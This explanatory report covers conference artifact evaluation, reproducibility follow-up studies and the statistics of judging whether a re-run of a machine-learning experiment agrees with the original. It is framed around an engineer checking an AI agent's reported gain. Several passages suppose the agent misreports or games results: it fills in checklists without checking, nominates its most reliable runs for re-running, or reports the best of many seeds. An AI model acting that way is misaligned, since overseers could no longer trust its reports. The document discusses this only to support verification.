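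An earlier study by Heumüller and colleagues (2020) found a small positive correlation between linking to an artifact and being cited. According to Winter and colleagues, it covered only ICSE research papers from years when the conference had no established artifact evaluation. Its result therefore applies to sharing artifacts, not to earning badges. The two results are also statistically compatible, because Winter and colleagues split their papers into small groups, which they acknowledge made differences harder to detect. Sharing an artifact may bring slightly more citations, but authors have no good reason to expect a badge to add to them.

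Authors can't count on many users either. When D'Elia and colleagues checked in 2025, the median EuroSys 2023 artifact on Zenodo, a public research archive, had 14 downloads, and the most popular had 189. Winter and colleagues found that the GitHub repositories of evaluated artifacts had more stars (users' bookmarks) and more continued development than others. These differences were modest, and evaluation may not have caused them, because authors with active projects are probably more willing to submit.

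Hardware deters some authors regardless of the rewards. D'Elia and colleagues note that some institutions forbid outsiders to log in, so evaluators cannot get remote access. Export controls can also limit which countries evaluators may come from. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) told authors for its 2026 conference that proposed experiments should take at most a day to run. Those with longer experiments were to design smaller versions and explain why these still supported the paper's analysis.

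Companies often can't share their material. Some authors surveyed by Timperley and colleagues said that contracts with industrial partners prohibited sharing. One had asked a partner for permission to release anonymised data, but the company refused because it feared lawsuits. Another complained that reviewers had criticised a paper written with practitioners for not sharing its data. D'Elia and colleagues add that systems conferences publish many papers about large companies' long-running services, which outsiders could hardly rebuild even with the code. Confidentiality is a smaller problem for a laboratory that re-runs its own agents' experiments, since the code and data can stay inside the laboratory.

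### What happens when conferences require artifacts

USENIX Security made sharing the default in 2025. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) told authors to make their research results available or explain why they could not. Under USENIX's *Submission instructions* for 2026, every accepted paper undergoes an artifact availability check before its final version is due. Later checks of whether the artifact works and reproduces the results remain optional.

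USENIX Security also tightened its rules on storage. In 2023, authors could earn the Available badge by linking to a fixed version of their artifact on GitHub, according to secartifacts. D'Elia and colleagues report that the conference has since followed NDSS in requiring an archive that issues DOIs.

Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, provide the best evidence on what such policies achieve. They wrote a program to find artifact links in nearly 9,000 papers published at the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing increased steadily. Recent policy changes coincided with a clear shift to stable hosting services, but not consistently with increases in sharing. Because the study covers several conferences and policies, it doesn't isolate the effect of the USENIX Security mandate. The results suggest that conferences can change where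 authors put their code more easily than whether they share it.

The badge counts for 2026 suggest that authors do little more than a mandate requires. The USENIX Security figures below come from secartifacts' *Results* as of June 2026. They probably cover only the first of two rounds, since second-round authors had deadlines in late May. At NDSS, authors request the badges they want, and IEEE S&P only "strongly encouraged" authors to share. The IEEE S&P counts come from secartifacts' *Results* for 2026.

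| Conference in 2026 | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced as a share of Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | about 150 | about 50 | about 44 | about 30% |
| NDSS | 112 | 97 | 70 | 63% |
| IEEE S&P | 56 | 46 | 37 | 66% |

At the two conferences that don't require authors to make their artifacts available, most authors who earned the Available badge also earned Reproduced. At USENIX Security, which does require it, about two-thirds stopped at that step. The mandate brought in authors who would not otherwise have volunteered. Nobody has tested the results of those who stopped, so stopping doesn't mean that their results are worse.

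D'Elia and colleagues still favour mandates, partly because authors who know from the start that they must release an artifact can prepare it while the paper is under review. They would exempt papers with industrial authors or partners, and papers that report practical experience. Some conferences on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, already require papers about tools to pass artifact evaluation.

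The EuroSys chairs also suggest a compromise for conferences that want to keep evaluation voluntary. Authors would state in the paper which results their artifact can reproduce. If the evaluation failed, the paper's reviewers would decide whether to accept the paper anyway. This would give authors a strong reason not to drop out, and failure would have a consequence, which it doesn't with most badges.

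Winter and colleagues propose moving the Available badge into the ordinary review of papers. They see little reason for a paper with a public artifact to lack the badge, and suspect that some authors don't know they can get it without a full evaluation.

### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

The figures so far come from other branches of computer science, so they don't directly cover the machine-learning experiments that the engineer's agent runs. Machine-learning conferences do not have artifact evaluation, according to D'Elia and colleagues, although volunteers re-examine some published papers through the separate ML Reproducibility Challenge.

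The main machine-learning conferences rely more on what authors say about their own work. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to submit a checklist with their paper, where they state, for example, whether they have released code and data, described the training settings and reported the computing power they used. They can answer "no" if they give a reason. Reviewers can read the answers, but no committee runs the code to confirm them.

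A checklist takes far less work than a re-run and applies to every submission, which avoids the problem of low participation. It can also remind authors to report something they would have forgotten. But an author who believes that a faulty script works will answer "yes" in good faith. An agent could fill in the form fluently without having checked anything, so the engineer would learn only what the agent claimed.

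### Why pass rates say little about other papers

Most submitted artifacts pass evaluation. At FSE from 2015 to 2018, the committee approved 86% of them. At NDSS in 2025, the Functional badge went to 97% of the artifacts whose authors requested it, and the Reproduced badge to 90%. Baldassarre and colleagues observe that most artifacts get the badges their authors request, and wonder whether some evaluators could spend their time better on other work.

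The 90% pass rate covers only security papers that were submitted for evaluation, so it doesn't show that 90% of all security papers are reproducible. Authors know their code better than anyone else, and those who expect it to fail can avoid embarrassment by not applying, as did the respondent who feared that their analysis was wrong. Authors can also fix problems during the evaluation, which raises the pass rate further.

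At EuroSys, about 110 of the 293 accepted papers applied for the Reproduced badge and 75 received it. The share of all accepted papers able to earn the badge could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the other 183 could have passed, to 88%, if all of them could have. We can't tell from the pass rate among applicants where in this range the true figure lies.

A paper without a badge may still have correct results. Its authors may have lacked the time, the right to release the data or a machine that evaluators could use. Because authors choose whether to take part, the pass rate is probably too optimistic as an estimate for all papers, but measuring the bias would require evaluating some papers whose authors did not volunteer.

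The engineer can avoid this problem by picking experiments to re-run at random, since she doesn't have to wait for volunteers. Suppose her agent runs 100 experiments and nominates 20 for re-running, and 19 of the re-runs agree with the original reports. She has learned little about the other 80, because the agent may have nominated its most reliable experiments. If she had picked the 20 at random, the same result would be good evidence that re-runs of most of the 100 would agree with the original reports.

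## Do evaluated artifacts run and reproduce their results later?

Evaluated artifacts run more often than other artifacts, but many stop working within a few years and some within months. In the largest follow-up test of artifacts with the Reproduced badge, only 44% ran. Researchers know less about whether artifacts still produce the same results, because most follow-up tests checked only whether the code ran.

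Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covered four applied security conferences, two of which had evaluation committees. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026) covered only artifacts with the top badge. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) re-ran software engineering experiments that used OpenAI's language models.

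| Papers | Artifacts | Limit on effort | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744 on machine learning, four leading security conferences, 2013–2022 | 298 | One hour of debugging, ten hours of training | Code runs; figure within 5% of the paper's | 44% ran, 20% matched |
| 2,009 at four applied security conferences, 2013–2023 | 579 | One hour of debugging, ten hours of training or installation | Code runs; figure within 10% of the paper's | 35% ran; 3.9% of papers had a working artifact designed to reproduce results |
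| Security papers with the Reproduced badge, from 2020 and a recent year | 97 | About one hour | Code installs and runs | 44% ran |
| 85 on language models, two software engineering conferences, 2024 | 18 that looked complete | 30 repeats or $500 per study | Paper's figures within the 95% range of the re-runs | Five ran; two partly reproduced, none fully |

### What the testers did

In both security studies, the testers followed the instructions that came with each artifact. If the code did not start, they spent up to an hour installing packages, correcting file paths and fixing errors. They needed some limit, since the 2023 study alone took about eight person-years of work and 10,000 hours of computing. But evaluators at SC21 spent an average of 13 hours on each artifact, so testers who spent longer might have got some of the failed artifacts to work.

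Training had a separate ten-hour limit because some models would have needed months. In 2023 the testers stopped training at ten hours and measured the partly trained model, which could make a sound result look wrong. The limit seems to have mattered little in 2025, when only 13 artifacts exceeded it. According to one set of instructions, results would be ready within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, but the testers had none after ten hours.

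The first study counted a figure as a match if it came within 5% of the published one, and the second allowed 10%. Both cite earlier work by Raff as their precedent. At any ordinary level of accuracy, a rerun could show none of the 1.2-point gain that the engineer's agent reported and still count as a match under either margin.

The testers were also generous in other ways. In 2023 they kept the most favourable outcome for each artifact, and in 2025 they counted an artifact as reproducing its paper even if it covered only some of the claims.

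Of the 298 artifacts in the 2023 study, 56% did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked some input or output that the testers needed, 4% gave different numbers from the paper, and 20% matched it. One program that supposedly improved a system's performance printed only "DONE!". An outsider could confirm a result for about 60 of the 744 papers, or 8%.

In 2025, 35% of the artifacts ran, most of them without any changes. About half did not run within the hour, and 11% needed hardware or a licence that the testers lacked. The study's totals are safer to use than its counts for each conference, which add up to 508 artifacts in the text and 548 in a chart, while the total is 579.

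The 3.9% refers to 78 papers with artifacts that ran and that the authors had designed to produce the paper's results. The abstract calls these artifacts reproducible, but the 78 is not a count of papers whose figures came within 10%. Roughly 125 other artifacts ran but did not include their papers' experiments. Some were tools that other researchers might find useful, though running them would not confirm any published figure.

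Machine-learning papers are probably easier to check than most. Training and testing a model normally includes measuring the accuracy that the paper reports, whereas a paper about a faster network protocol needs a separate script to measure speed. In the 2025 study, 39% of the 115 machine-learning artifacts ran, close to the 44% in 2023.

### Whether evaluated artifacts do better

In a 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the share of papers with code after 2020, when the first of the four conferences set up an artifact evaluation committee. They concluded that committees had "yet to achieve their intended goals". This finding does not prove that artifact evaluation failed, because the test measured only whether authors shared code, not whether the code ran.

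It was also a weak test of the committees' effect on sharing. The p-value was 0.068, meaning a difference at least as large would occur about 7% of the time by chance alone. This is too high to establish an effect, but it is hardly evidence of no effect. USENIX Security was the only one of the four conferences with a committee between 2020 and 2022, so the test mostly compared earlier and later papers at conferences that had no committee in either period.

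At USENIX Security, artifacts submitted to the artifact evaluation committee worked more often than those that were not. The numbers were too small for a significance test, and Olszewski and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

The 2025 study had more data. The conferences ACSAC (computer security applications) and WiSec (wireless and mobile security) both introduced artifact evaluation committees in 2017. From then until 2023, 79% of ACSAC's artifacts and 58% of WiSec's were evaluated. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were more likely to run than the others, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ranged from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so the data don't show whether evaluation helped there.

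Olszewski and colleagues think the committees' methods explain the difference. At ACSAC, authors had a month-long evaluation in which they could repeatedly fix problems that evaluators found. At WiSec, authors submitted a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer) with a script for each result, and the committee tried it and reported back. Letting authors fix problems seems likely to help, but the two intervals overlap, so the study does not establish that ACSAC's committee had a larger effect than WiSec's. ACSAC was also growing and may have had more people or money for evaluation.

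Grouping the combined results from both conferences by badge shows a clearer pattern. The table uses the percentages in the study's chart, which differ slightly from those in its text.

| Artifacts at ACSAC and WiSec, 2017–2023 | Ran | Did not run | Needed special resources or too much time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not submitted for evaluation | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Available badge (20 artifacts) | 21% | 42% | 37% |
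| Functional badge (140) | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| Reproduced badge (22) | 64% | 27% | 9% |

Artifacts with the Available badge did only slightly better than unevaluated ones, as expected, since that badge doesn't require working code. Functional artifacts did much better than Available ones. Reproduced artifacts did slightly better still, but with only 22 artifacts, that last difference could be due to chance.

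Individual badges could be badly wrong. One paper had all three badges, but its public artifact produced only supplementary figures that did not support the main claims. Another had the Available badge, but its link led to an empty repository. Badges could also be too low. Two papers had only the Functional badge, probably because their authors had not applied for a higher one, but the testers reproduced their published results.

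### The top badge under test

Mirkovic and two colleagues ran the hardest test of the Reproduced badge, on 97 artifacts from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference. They acted as researchers who wanted to build on the work. They relied on the published instructions and could search the web and ask AI tools for help, but they did not contact the authors. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), a news article from the institute where the three work, reports that some artifacts failed at each stage of the test.

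| Stage | Artifacts left |
|---|---|
| All had the Reproduced badge | 97 |
| The testers could find the artifact and its essential parts | 85 |
| It needed no unusual hardware or software | 62 |
| It ran within an hour | 43 |
| It took less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

The 44% success rate counts the 23 artifacts that needed unusual resources as failures, though some may work on the right equipment. Without them, 43 of 74 artifacts ran, or 58%. On the same basis, about 14 of 20 ran in the 2025 study of ACSAC and WiSec. The two samples are not fully independent, because both include ACSAC artifacts, but they suggest that a competent stranger with suitable equipment and an hour will fail to run perhaps three to four in ten artifacts with the top badge.

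Neither figure measures how many results still reproduce because, as Ballon notes, the researchers did not assess whether the papers' claims were valid. An artifact could run to completion, output a number far from the published one, and still count among the 43.

In a small check within the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues followed the same appendices that the evaluators had used for 19 machine-learning papers from USENIX Security 2022. They agreed with the committee's badges for 15, a better result than in the other tests. Most of the disagreements came from data that only the committee could access or from software packages that no longer installed properly, usually failing near the end of installation. Good appendices probably explain much of the difference from the other tests, although 19 papers are too few for much confidence.

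Artifacts with the Reusable badge, which is supposed to require more than Functional, did worse in software engineering. Angermeir and colleagues examined papers with this badge on language models from two major 2024 conferences, one year after the conferences. Four artifacts were incomplete, three did not work and one had inadequate instructions. The study reports these eight failures as half of 16 badged papers, but its counts by conference add up to 15, which would make the share slightly more than half.

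These failures are harder to explain by age. According to a preliminary check by Angermeir and colleagues, authors had not changed most of the artifacts since the conferences. If a file is missing from an unchanged artifact, it was presumably missing when the committee awarded the badge. But the records of the individual evaluations are not public, and Angermeir and colleagues do not go as far as blaming the evaluators.

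### How artifacts age

An artifact can fail even if nobody changes it, because the website that hosts it may close or the software it depends on may change. Experiments that use a commercial language model can also fail if the company withdraws the model.

Links are the easiest part of an artifact to preserve. Winter and colleagues tested the artifact links in their sample of papers from 2011 to 2020. Among papers with links, at least one link still worked for 99.9% of evaluated papers that also had the Available badge, 91% of evaluated papers without that badge, and 90% of papers with no badge. The Available badge therefore seems to have made a large difference to whether links survived, and evaluation alone almost none.

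The likely reason is where authors put their files. About 23% of links to university and other institutional websites were broken, compared with 4% for GitHub and similar services and 1% for links that used a DOI or similar permanent identifier. The Available badge dates only from 2017, so papers that have it are newer, and some of their links may still break. Winter and colleagues still think it reasonable to conclude that better hosting kept the links working.

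Links in recent papers also break. In the 2025 security study, more than half of the 56 broken links to code came from papers published in the previous four years.

Software packages are a bigger problem. A typical machine-learning script relies on dozens of packages that other people maintain, and an update to one of them can stop the script from running. Olszewski and colleagues found artifacts from as late as 2022 that needed the first version of the machine-learning package TensorFlow, which the standard installer no longer provided. Ballon reports that three of the 97 artifacts with the top badge became unusable within four months of evaluation.

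Authors can slow this down by recording the exact version of each package, but many don't, even when their paper has a badge. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) looked for such defects in 640 papers, 63 of which had badges. They inspected the papers and their artifacts by hand but did not run the experiments. The results for 2025, the year with the most badges, were mixed.

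| Defects in papers from 2025 | Papers with a badge (34) | Papers without a badge (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Code missing, incomplete or impossible to run | 7 (21%) | 46 (34%) |
| Versions of software, data or models missing or unclear | 17 (50%) | 52 (39%) |

Badged papers had fewer code problems, partly because a paper that shared no code counted as defective and could hardly have earned a badge. They had more version problems, possibly because an inspector finds more when there is more material to inspect, though with 34 papers the difference may also be chance. Half of the badged papers lacked information that someone would need to rebuild the experiment later. Of the 17 papers with all three of the Available, Functional and Reusable badges, five still had a code defect.

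Packaging an experiment with its software in a container or virtual machine offers more protection than a list of versions, but the protection is incomplete because building a container often requires downloading packages. The testers in 2025 found several containers whose build instructions no longer worked.

Packaging an artifact cannot preserve a model that runs on a company's servers. At least four of the 18 artifacts that Angermeir and colleagues tried to run depended on models that OpenAI had already withdrawn. Ten of the 18 did not record the exact model version they used. An agent that calls a commercial model in its experiment would create the same problem, so the engineer would need to re-run the experiment while the model was still available.

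### Upkeep, instructions and reuse

Updating an old artifact can keep it working, and evaluated artifacts are updated slightly more often than others. Winter and colleagues compared 1,920 GitHub repositories and found that the distributions for evaluated and other artifacts differed by at most about 11 percentage points on any measure of upkeep.

Evaluated artifacts also have longer instructions. Winter and colleagues drew random samples of 100 evaluated artifacts and 100 others. Nearly the same number in each sample had a README, the file that normally explains how to use the code, but the READMEs averaged 1,389 words for evaluated artifacts and 645 for the others. Good instructions seem to help artifacts run. In the 2025 security study, just under half of the artifacts with complete instructions ran, compared with a fifth of those with an empty README.

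The evidence on reuse is inconclusive. Winter and colleagues searched the papers in their dataset for links to artifacts by other authors. Sixty-one papers linked to 48 evaluated artifacts, and 138 papers linked to 40 artifacts that had not passed evaluation. A few popular tools could account for the larger number of papers. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that an artifact should perhaps count as reusable only after somebody has reused it, which would at least be easy to verify.

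*Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026), a position paper by two of the researchers behind the 97-artifact study, argues that evaluation has improved artifacts' availability and quality but has not yet increased reuse. It proposes letting other researchers update an artifact after publication, with each new version linked to the original. This would help people who want to build on the work. But a reader who wants to check the original result still needs the original code and the software it ran on, since a heavily revised version may reproduce the result partly because of the revisions.

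### How much credit the committees deserve

Some of the gap between evaluated and other artifacts would probably exist even without committees, because authors who know their code is messy tend not to submit it, as the previous section explained. At ACSAC most authors did submit, so the comparison group contains at most about 50 artifacts, which may be unusually poor.

Evaluated artifacts also had an advantage because they were newer on average and had less time to break. In the last two years of the ACSAC data, more than 90% of artifacts went through evaluation, a higher share than over the whole period. Across all four conferences in that study, the share of papers with a runnable artifact rose from about 1% in 2013 to 21% in 2023. Much of this rise happened because more authors shared code, but some may reflect that recent code has had less time to break.

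The committee does improve an artifact when an evaluator reports a missing file and the author adds it. Later users benefit only if the author publishes the repaired version intact, which did not always happen at EuroSys. Changes after the evaluation can also help. When testers of ACSAC and WiSec artifacts got further than the badge suggested, they found that the authors had last edited the code after the committee's deadline.

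Committees that let authors fix problems probably make artifacts more likely to run, but none of these studies can show by how much. A conference could measure the effect by randomly choosing which volunteered artifacts to evaluate, then having outsiders run all of them a year later, including those that weren't evaluated. This would be unpopular with authors whose artifacts weren't chosen, because they couldn't earn a badge.

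### Failed runs and false results

In the 2023 study, far more artifacts failed to run at all than gave a different result from the paper, much as at SIGMOD in 2008. The low success rates in these studies therefore do not mean that most of the papers were wrong. About 70 artifacts in the 2023 study produced a figure that the testers could compare with the paper, and 59 of these matched. The ten-hour limit on training may have caused some of the 11 mismatches.

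Papers whose artifacts don't run may have wrong results more often than papers whose artifacts do, because authors who package their code carelessly may also run their experiments carelessly. The studies provide no way to test this. A program that crashes neither confirms nor refutes its paper's claim.

A matching figure has limits as well, because any error in the code carries over into the re-run, as Olszewski and colleagues point out.

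Experiments on commercial language models can fail in a more confusing way, because the code may run but give a very different result. One of the papers that Angermeir and colleagues re-ran had used GPT-4 to translate programs between programming languages, and it reported success for 79.9% of translations from Python. In 15 re-runs, the average success rate never rose above 56%.

The original figure may have been wrong, or it may have been right for a model and set-up that nobody can now identify. The original authors had not recorded which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to assemble the software for running the translated programs, because the artifact did not include all of it.

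Another of the re-run papers proposed a better way to prompt a model to summarize code. With the newer version of GPT-3.5 available to Angermeir and colleagues, the method still slightly beat the ordinary prompt for Java but did worse for Python and PHP. A developer who followed the paper's advice with that version would sometimes get worse summaries, even if the original experiment was correct.

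By contrast, the findings of a paper on software for analysing computer logs held up for most purposes, though Angermeir and colleagues counted it as only partly reproduced. The re-runs covered 32 of its figures, and 25 fell within the expected range. Several others missed narrowly. For example, one published score was 0.857, and the lowest score in the re-runs was 0.862.

The engineer is in a better position than any of these testers because she can re-run her agent's experiment within days, on the same machines and with the same packages and models. Ageing would therefore explain very few failures, so if the second run crashed or gave a different figure, she would have good reason to suspect the experiment itself.

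## When does a second run of a machine-learning experiment count as agreement?

A different figure is suspicious only if the difference is larger than chance would explain. Training a model involves randomness, so the engineer's second run will probably not show a gain of exactly 1.2 points, even on the same machine with the same packages. Because the agent claimed an improvement over an older method, she has to rerun the older method as well as the new one.

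### Why identical code gives different numbers

Training a neural network starts from random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and usually goes through the data in random order. A generator computes these random numbers as a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed, so a different seed gives a slightly different model.

Fixing the seed removes much of this variation, but several obstacles remain. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes those the company Gensyn met when it trained a language model so that outsiders can repeat any step exactly. The same seed produces different sequences of random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Adding GPUs usually changes the order of the training data.

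Arithmetic is another source of differences. Computers round after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DASH*. In a common number format, adding one millionth to a hundred million and then subtracting the hundred million gives zero, but the result is one millionth if the hundred millions are cancelled first. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, and in its faster modes it may add their partial results in whatever order they finish. Qiang and colleagues repeated one training computation ten times on identical inputs, and the largest discrepancies averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

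Such small errors can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced a model that performed substantially differently.

Different library versions can also change the numbers without stopping the script, and the person re-running it often can't tell which versions the original used. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, checked about 1,000 code repositories linked from papers at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 39% contained one of the two usual files for listing required packages.

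Sometimes nobody finds out why two runs differ. The code behind *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026), a study of software for screening medical papers, set its random seeds explicitly, but two consecutive runs of the same command gave different values. The researchers suspected an optimisation in one library and switched it off, but the values still differed. They stopped looking for the cause and reported how much the results varied.

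Experiments that call a commercial language model over the internet also vary because the provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that these services give different answers to the same request mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, changes. Willison (2025) quotes the argument on his blog.

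*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measured how much a search program's results varied between runs when it called a hosted model. The program ran eight times on 120 tasks with the same seed and starting samples. The score changed on 23 tasks, and the total under strict marking ranged from 58 to 64. The provider can also replace or withdraw the model, as OpenAI had done with several that Angermeir and colleagues needed.

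### How much results vary

The most extensive recent measurements come from Coakley and Gundersen (2026), who ran 186 experiments 100 times each for *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, changing only the seed. The table shows five of their 28 image-recognition experiments, including those with the smallest and largest standard deviations. ResNets are a family of image-recognition networks, and the number after the name is the number of layers.

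| Model and dataset | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Best run minus worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 93.56 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.19 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.05 | 0.61 | 3.19 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 67.94 | 1.41 | 6.58 |
| ResNet101, Oxford Flowers | 81.00 | 1.78 | 9.02 |

Suppose the agent's model varies from run to run about as much as ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the new training method had no effect and the agent ran each method once, the new method would still score at least 1.2 points higher in about 8% of comparisons.

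The engineer can't safely use a similar model's standard deviation. On the same dataset, ResNet56 varied about three times as much as both the smaller ResNet20 and the larger ResNet110. She should measure the variation in her own experiment, ideally with more than the three to ten runs that Coakley and Gundersen describe as typical.

Their figures may also understate how much results vary between machines, because they deliberately kept the hardware and software the same. They cite Pham and colleagues, who found that hardware and software effects alone could change a model's overall accuracy by up to 2.9%. Zhuang and colleagues found that the variation from different sources of randomness is not additive, and that removing one source does little to reduce the total.

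Published rankings can depend on the random seed. The published scores of two systems for recognising names in text were 90.94 and 91.21. When Reimers and Gurevych ran both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score generally did better.

More runs give a more precise average, but the individual results still vary as much. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports results from training one network eight times and then another 80 times. The standard deviation was about 3 points in both cases, so the standard error of the average, or its typical chance error, is about 1.1 points for eight runs and about 0.3 for 80.

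### Comparing two sets of runs

Demanding identical numbers would be too strict. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers. They called an experiment "identical" if the results matched exactly, "consistent" if different numbers led to the same conclusion, and "failed" otherwise. Six papers had no failures among the experiments the team completed, but only one of the six gave identical results throughout.

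To decide whether different numbers are consistent, the engineer can compare the averages of two sets of runs. Say there were n original runs and m new ones, all independent, and single runs have standard deviation s. The variance of the original average is s²/n and that of the new one is s²/m. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error of the difference = s × √(1/n + 1/m)

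In the agent's experiment, the baseline (the older method) scored 80.0 and the new method 81.2. Suppose that s, the standard deviation between runs, is 0.6, and that the engineer repeats the new method three times to match three original runs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.6 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.49. If the averages differ only by chance, the difference should be less than 1.96 × 0.49, or 0.96 points, about 95% of the time. That assumes she knows s from many earlier runs. If she estimates it from these six runs, the limit rises to about 1.36 points.

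Now suppose her three runs average 80.3. This is 0.9 points below the claim and inside the narrower band, so the re-run agrees with the original. But it is only 0.3 points above the original baseline, so three-quarters of the gain is gone. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between 80.3 and either the claimed score or the baseline.

Whether the second run counts as agreement depends heavily on s. If the model varied as little as ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the band would be 0.27 points either way, and 80.3 would contradict the claim. If it varied as much as ResNet101 on Oxford Flowers, the band would be 2.85 points, and even an average of 78.5, well below the baseline, would count as agreement.

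A fixed percentage margin does not account for this variation. Under the 10% margin used in one of the follow-up studies, any result from 73.1 to 89.3 would count as agreement, including the baseline. Raff (2019), who attempted to reimplement 255 papers for *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, used that margin only as a last resort. When a paper compared methods, he checked whether at least 90% of the new method's rankings matched the published ones. That check is sensible for a paper with many datasets, but on a single dataset, a method with no effect would still rank above the baseline about half the time.

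The engineer should therefore test the gain itself, which requires re-running the baseline too. If a library update lowered every score by 0.9 points, the new method would score 80.3 and the baseline 79.1, and the gain would still be the full 1.2. If the baseline still scored 80.0, the gain would be only 0.3. The new method scores 80.3 in both cases, so she can't tell them apart by re-running it alone.

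Rerunning a baseline does not make the comparison fair. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) describes a line of research in which papers changed several things at once, making the gains from their main idea look larger than they were. If the agent spent days tuning the new method and none tuning the baseline, rerunning both with the agent's settings would preserve the new method's advantage.

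She should also check more than whether the new gain is statistically compatible with the old one. Each gain is a difference between two averages, so with three runs in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference between the gains is 0.69 points, and gains within about 1.36 points of each other count as compatible. A re-run that showed no gain would be only 1.2 points from the claim, so it would count as agreement.

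She would do better to decide in advance what gain would make the method worth using. Suppose she chooses 0.5 points. Three new runs of each method would estimate the gain to within 0.96 points, which is too imprecise, so she does eleven of each, which would estimate it to within 0.50. A measured gain of 1.2 would then put the true gain between about 0.7 and 1.7, and she could accept the method. A measured loss of 0.1 would rule out a gain of 0.5. A measured gain of 0.3 would not settle whether the true gain reaches 0.5, so she would have to do more runs or treat the claim as unconfirmed.

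The calculation also requires independent runs. In *The Price of an Explanation*, repeats within one run shared the same chance variation from the hosted model. Averaging three of them reduced the standard error only from 1.86 tasks to 1.71, whereas three independent runs would have reduced it to about 1.07. When two versions of an experiment share a source of chance variation, such as the same starting samples, the researchers compare them pair by pair so that it cancels out.

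The 95% band assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve. That assumption seems reasonable for image recognition, where Coakley and Gundersen found mostly mild departures from the curve. Forecasting models more often had very lopsided results and produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs. A single terrible re-run of a forecasting model may therefore be bad luck, and the engineer would need more runs to find out.

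### Exact repetition and what it costs

The engineer could avoid setting a tolerance by making the computation deterministic, so that the same code, data and seed give exactly the same output. Any discrepancy would then mean that something had changed, or that the agent had not obtained the number the way it reported. Coakley and Gundersen used the settings that software libraries offer for deterministic computation. To check that these settings worked across their computers, they briefly trained each model with the same seed on every machine and compared the accuracy.

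She would have to turn these settings on before the agent's original run, because a deterministic re-run can't be expected to match a non-deterministic original exactly.

An exact match would confirm the reported number, but it would not show that the method works. Suppose the new method has no effect, and the agent tries ten seeds and reports the best run. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds, that run would beat the baseline mean by about 0.9 points on average. Repeating it with the same seed would reproduce the false gain, while runs with new seeds would probably show that it was luck. The engineer therefore also needs runs with new seeds to check whether the method works.

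On one type of machine, determinism slows training only moderately. Qiang and colleagues studied attention, the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text to one another. In widely used software, deterministic mode slows attention's backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, by up to 37.9%. The researchers reordered the work and made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. Determinism usually slows the other main operations only slightly, so training as a whole slows by less than 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from a Chinese company, has a training system that is deterministic from end to end.

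Running a trained model deterministically is also slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34% in SGLang, a program for serving language models. A newer approach, LLM-42, enforces determinism only for the requests that need it, so a laboratory could make its evaluations deterministic and run its other work at full speed.

Exact agreement across different types of hardware slows training far more. On one machine with eight GPUs, ordinary software trained the Open-1B model 6.8 times as fast as the reproducible version that Gensyn used. It was 12.2 times as fast when both versions used the same number format, and the gap narrowed as Gensyn added machines. An outside auditor with different equipment may need this kind of reproducibility, but a laboratory that re-runs an experiment on the same type of machine can use the settings that slow training less.

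### When full training is too expensive

If one training run takes a month, the engineer can't repeat it eleven times for each method, but she can still check parts of the experiment. cTuning concedes in its guidance for the MICRO conference that such experiments may have to go without the Reproduced badge.

| Option | What she runs | What a match supports | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
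| Evaluation only | The saved final model on the test data | This model gets the reported accuracy | How the agent trained the model, and whether the gain survives a new seed |
| Start from a saved checkpoint | The rest of the training, then the evaluation | The last part of training leads to the reported result | Everything before the checkpoint |
| Repeat a segment | The steps between two checkpoints | Those steps were run as described | All other steps, the evaluation and the value of the method |
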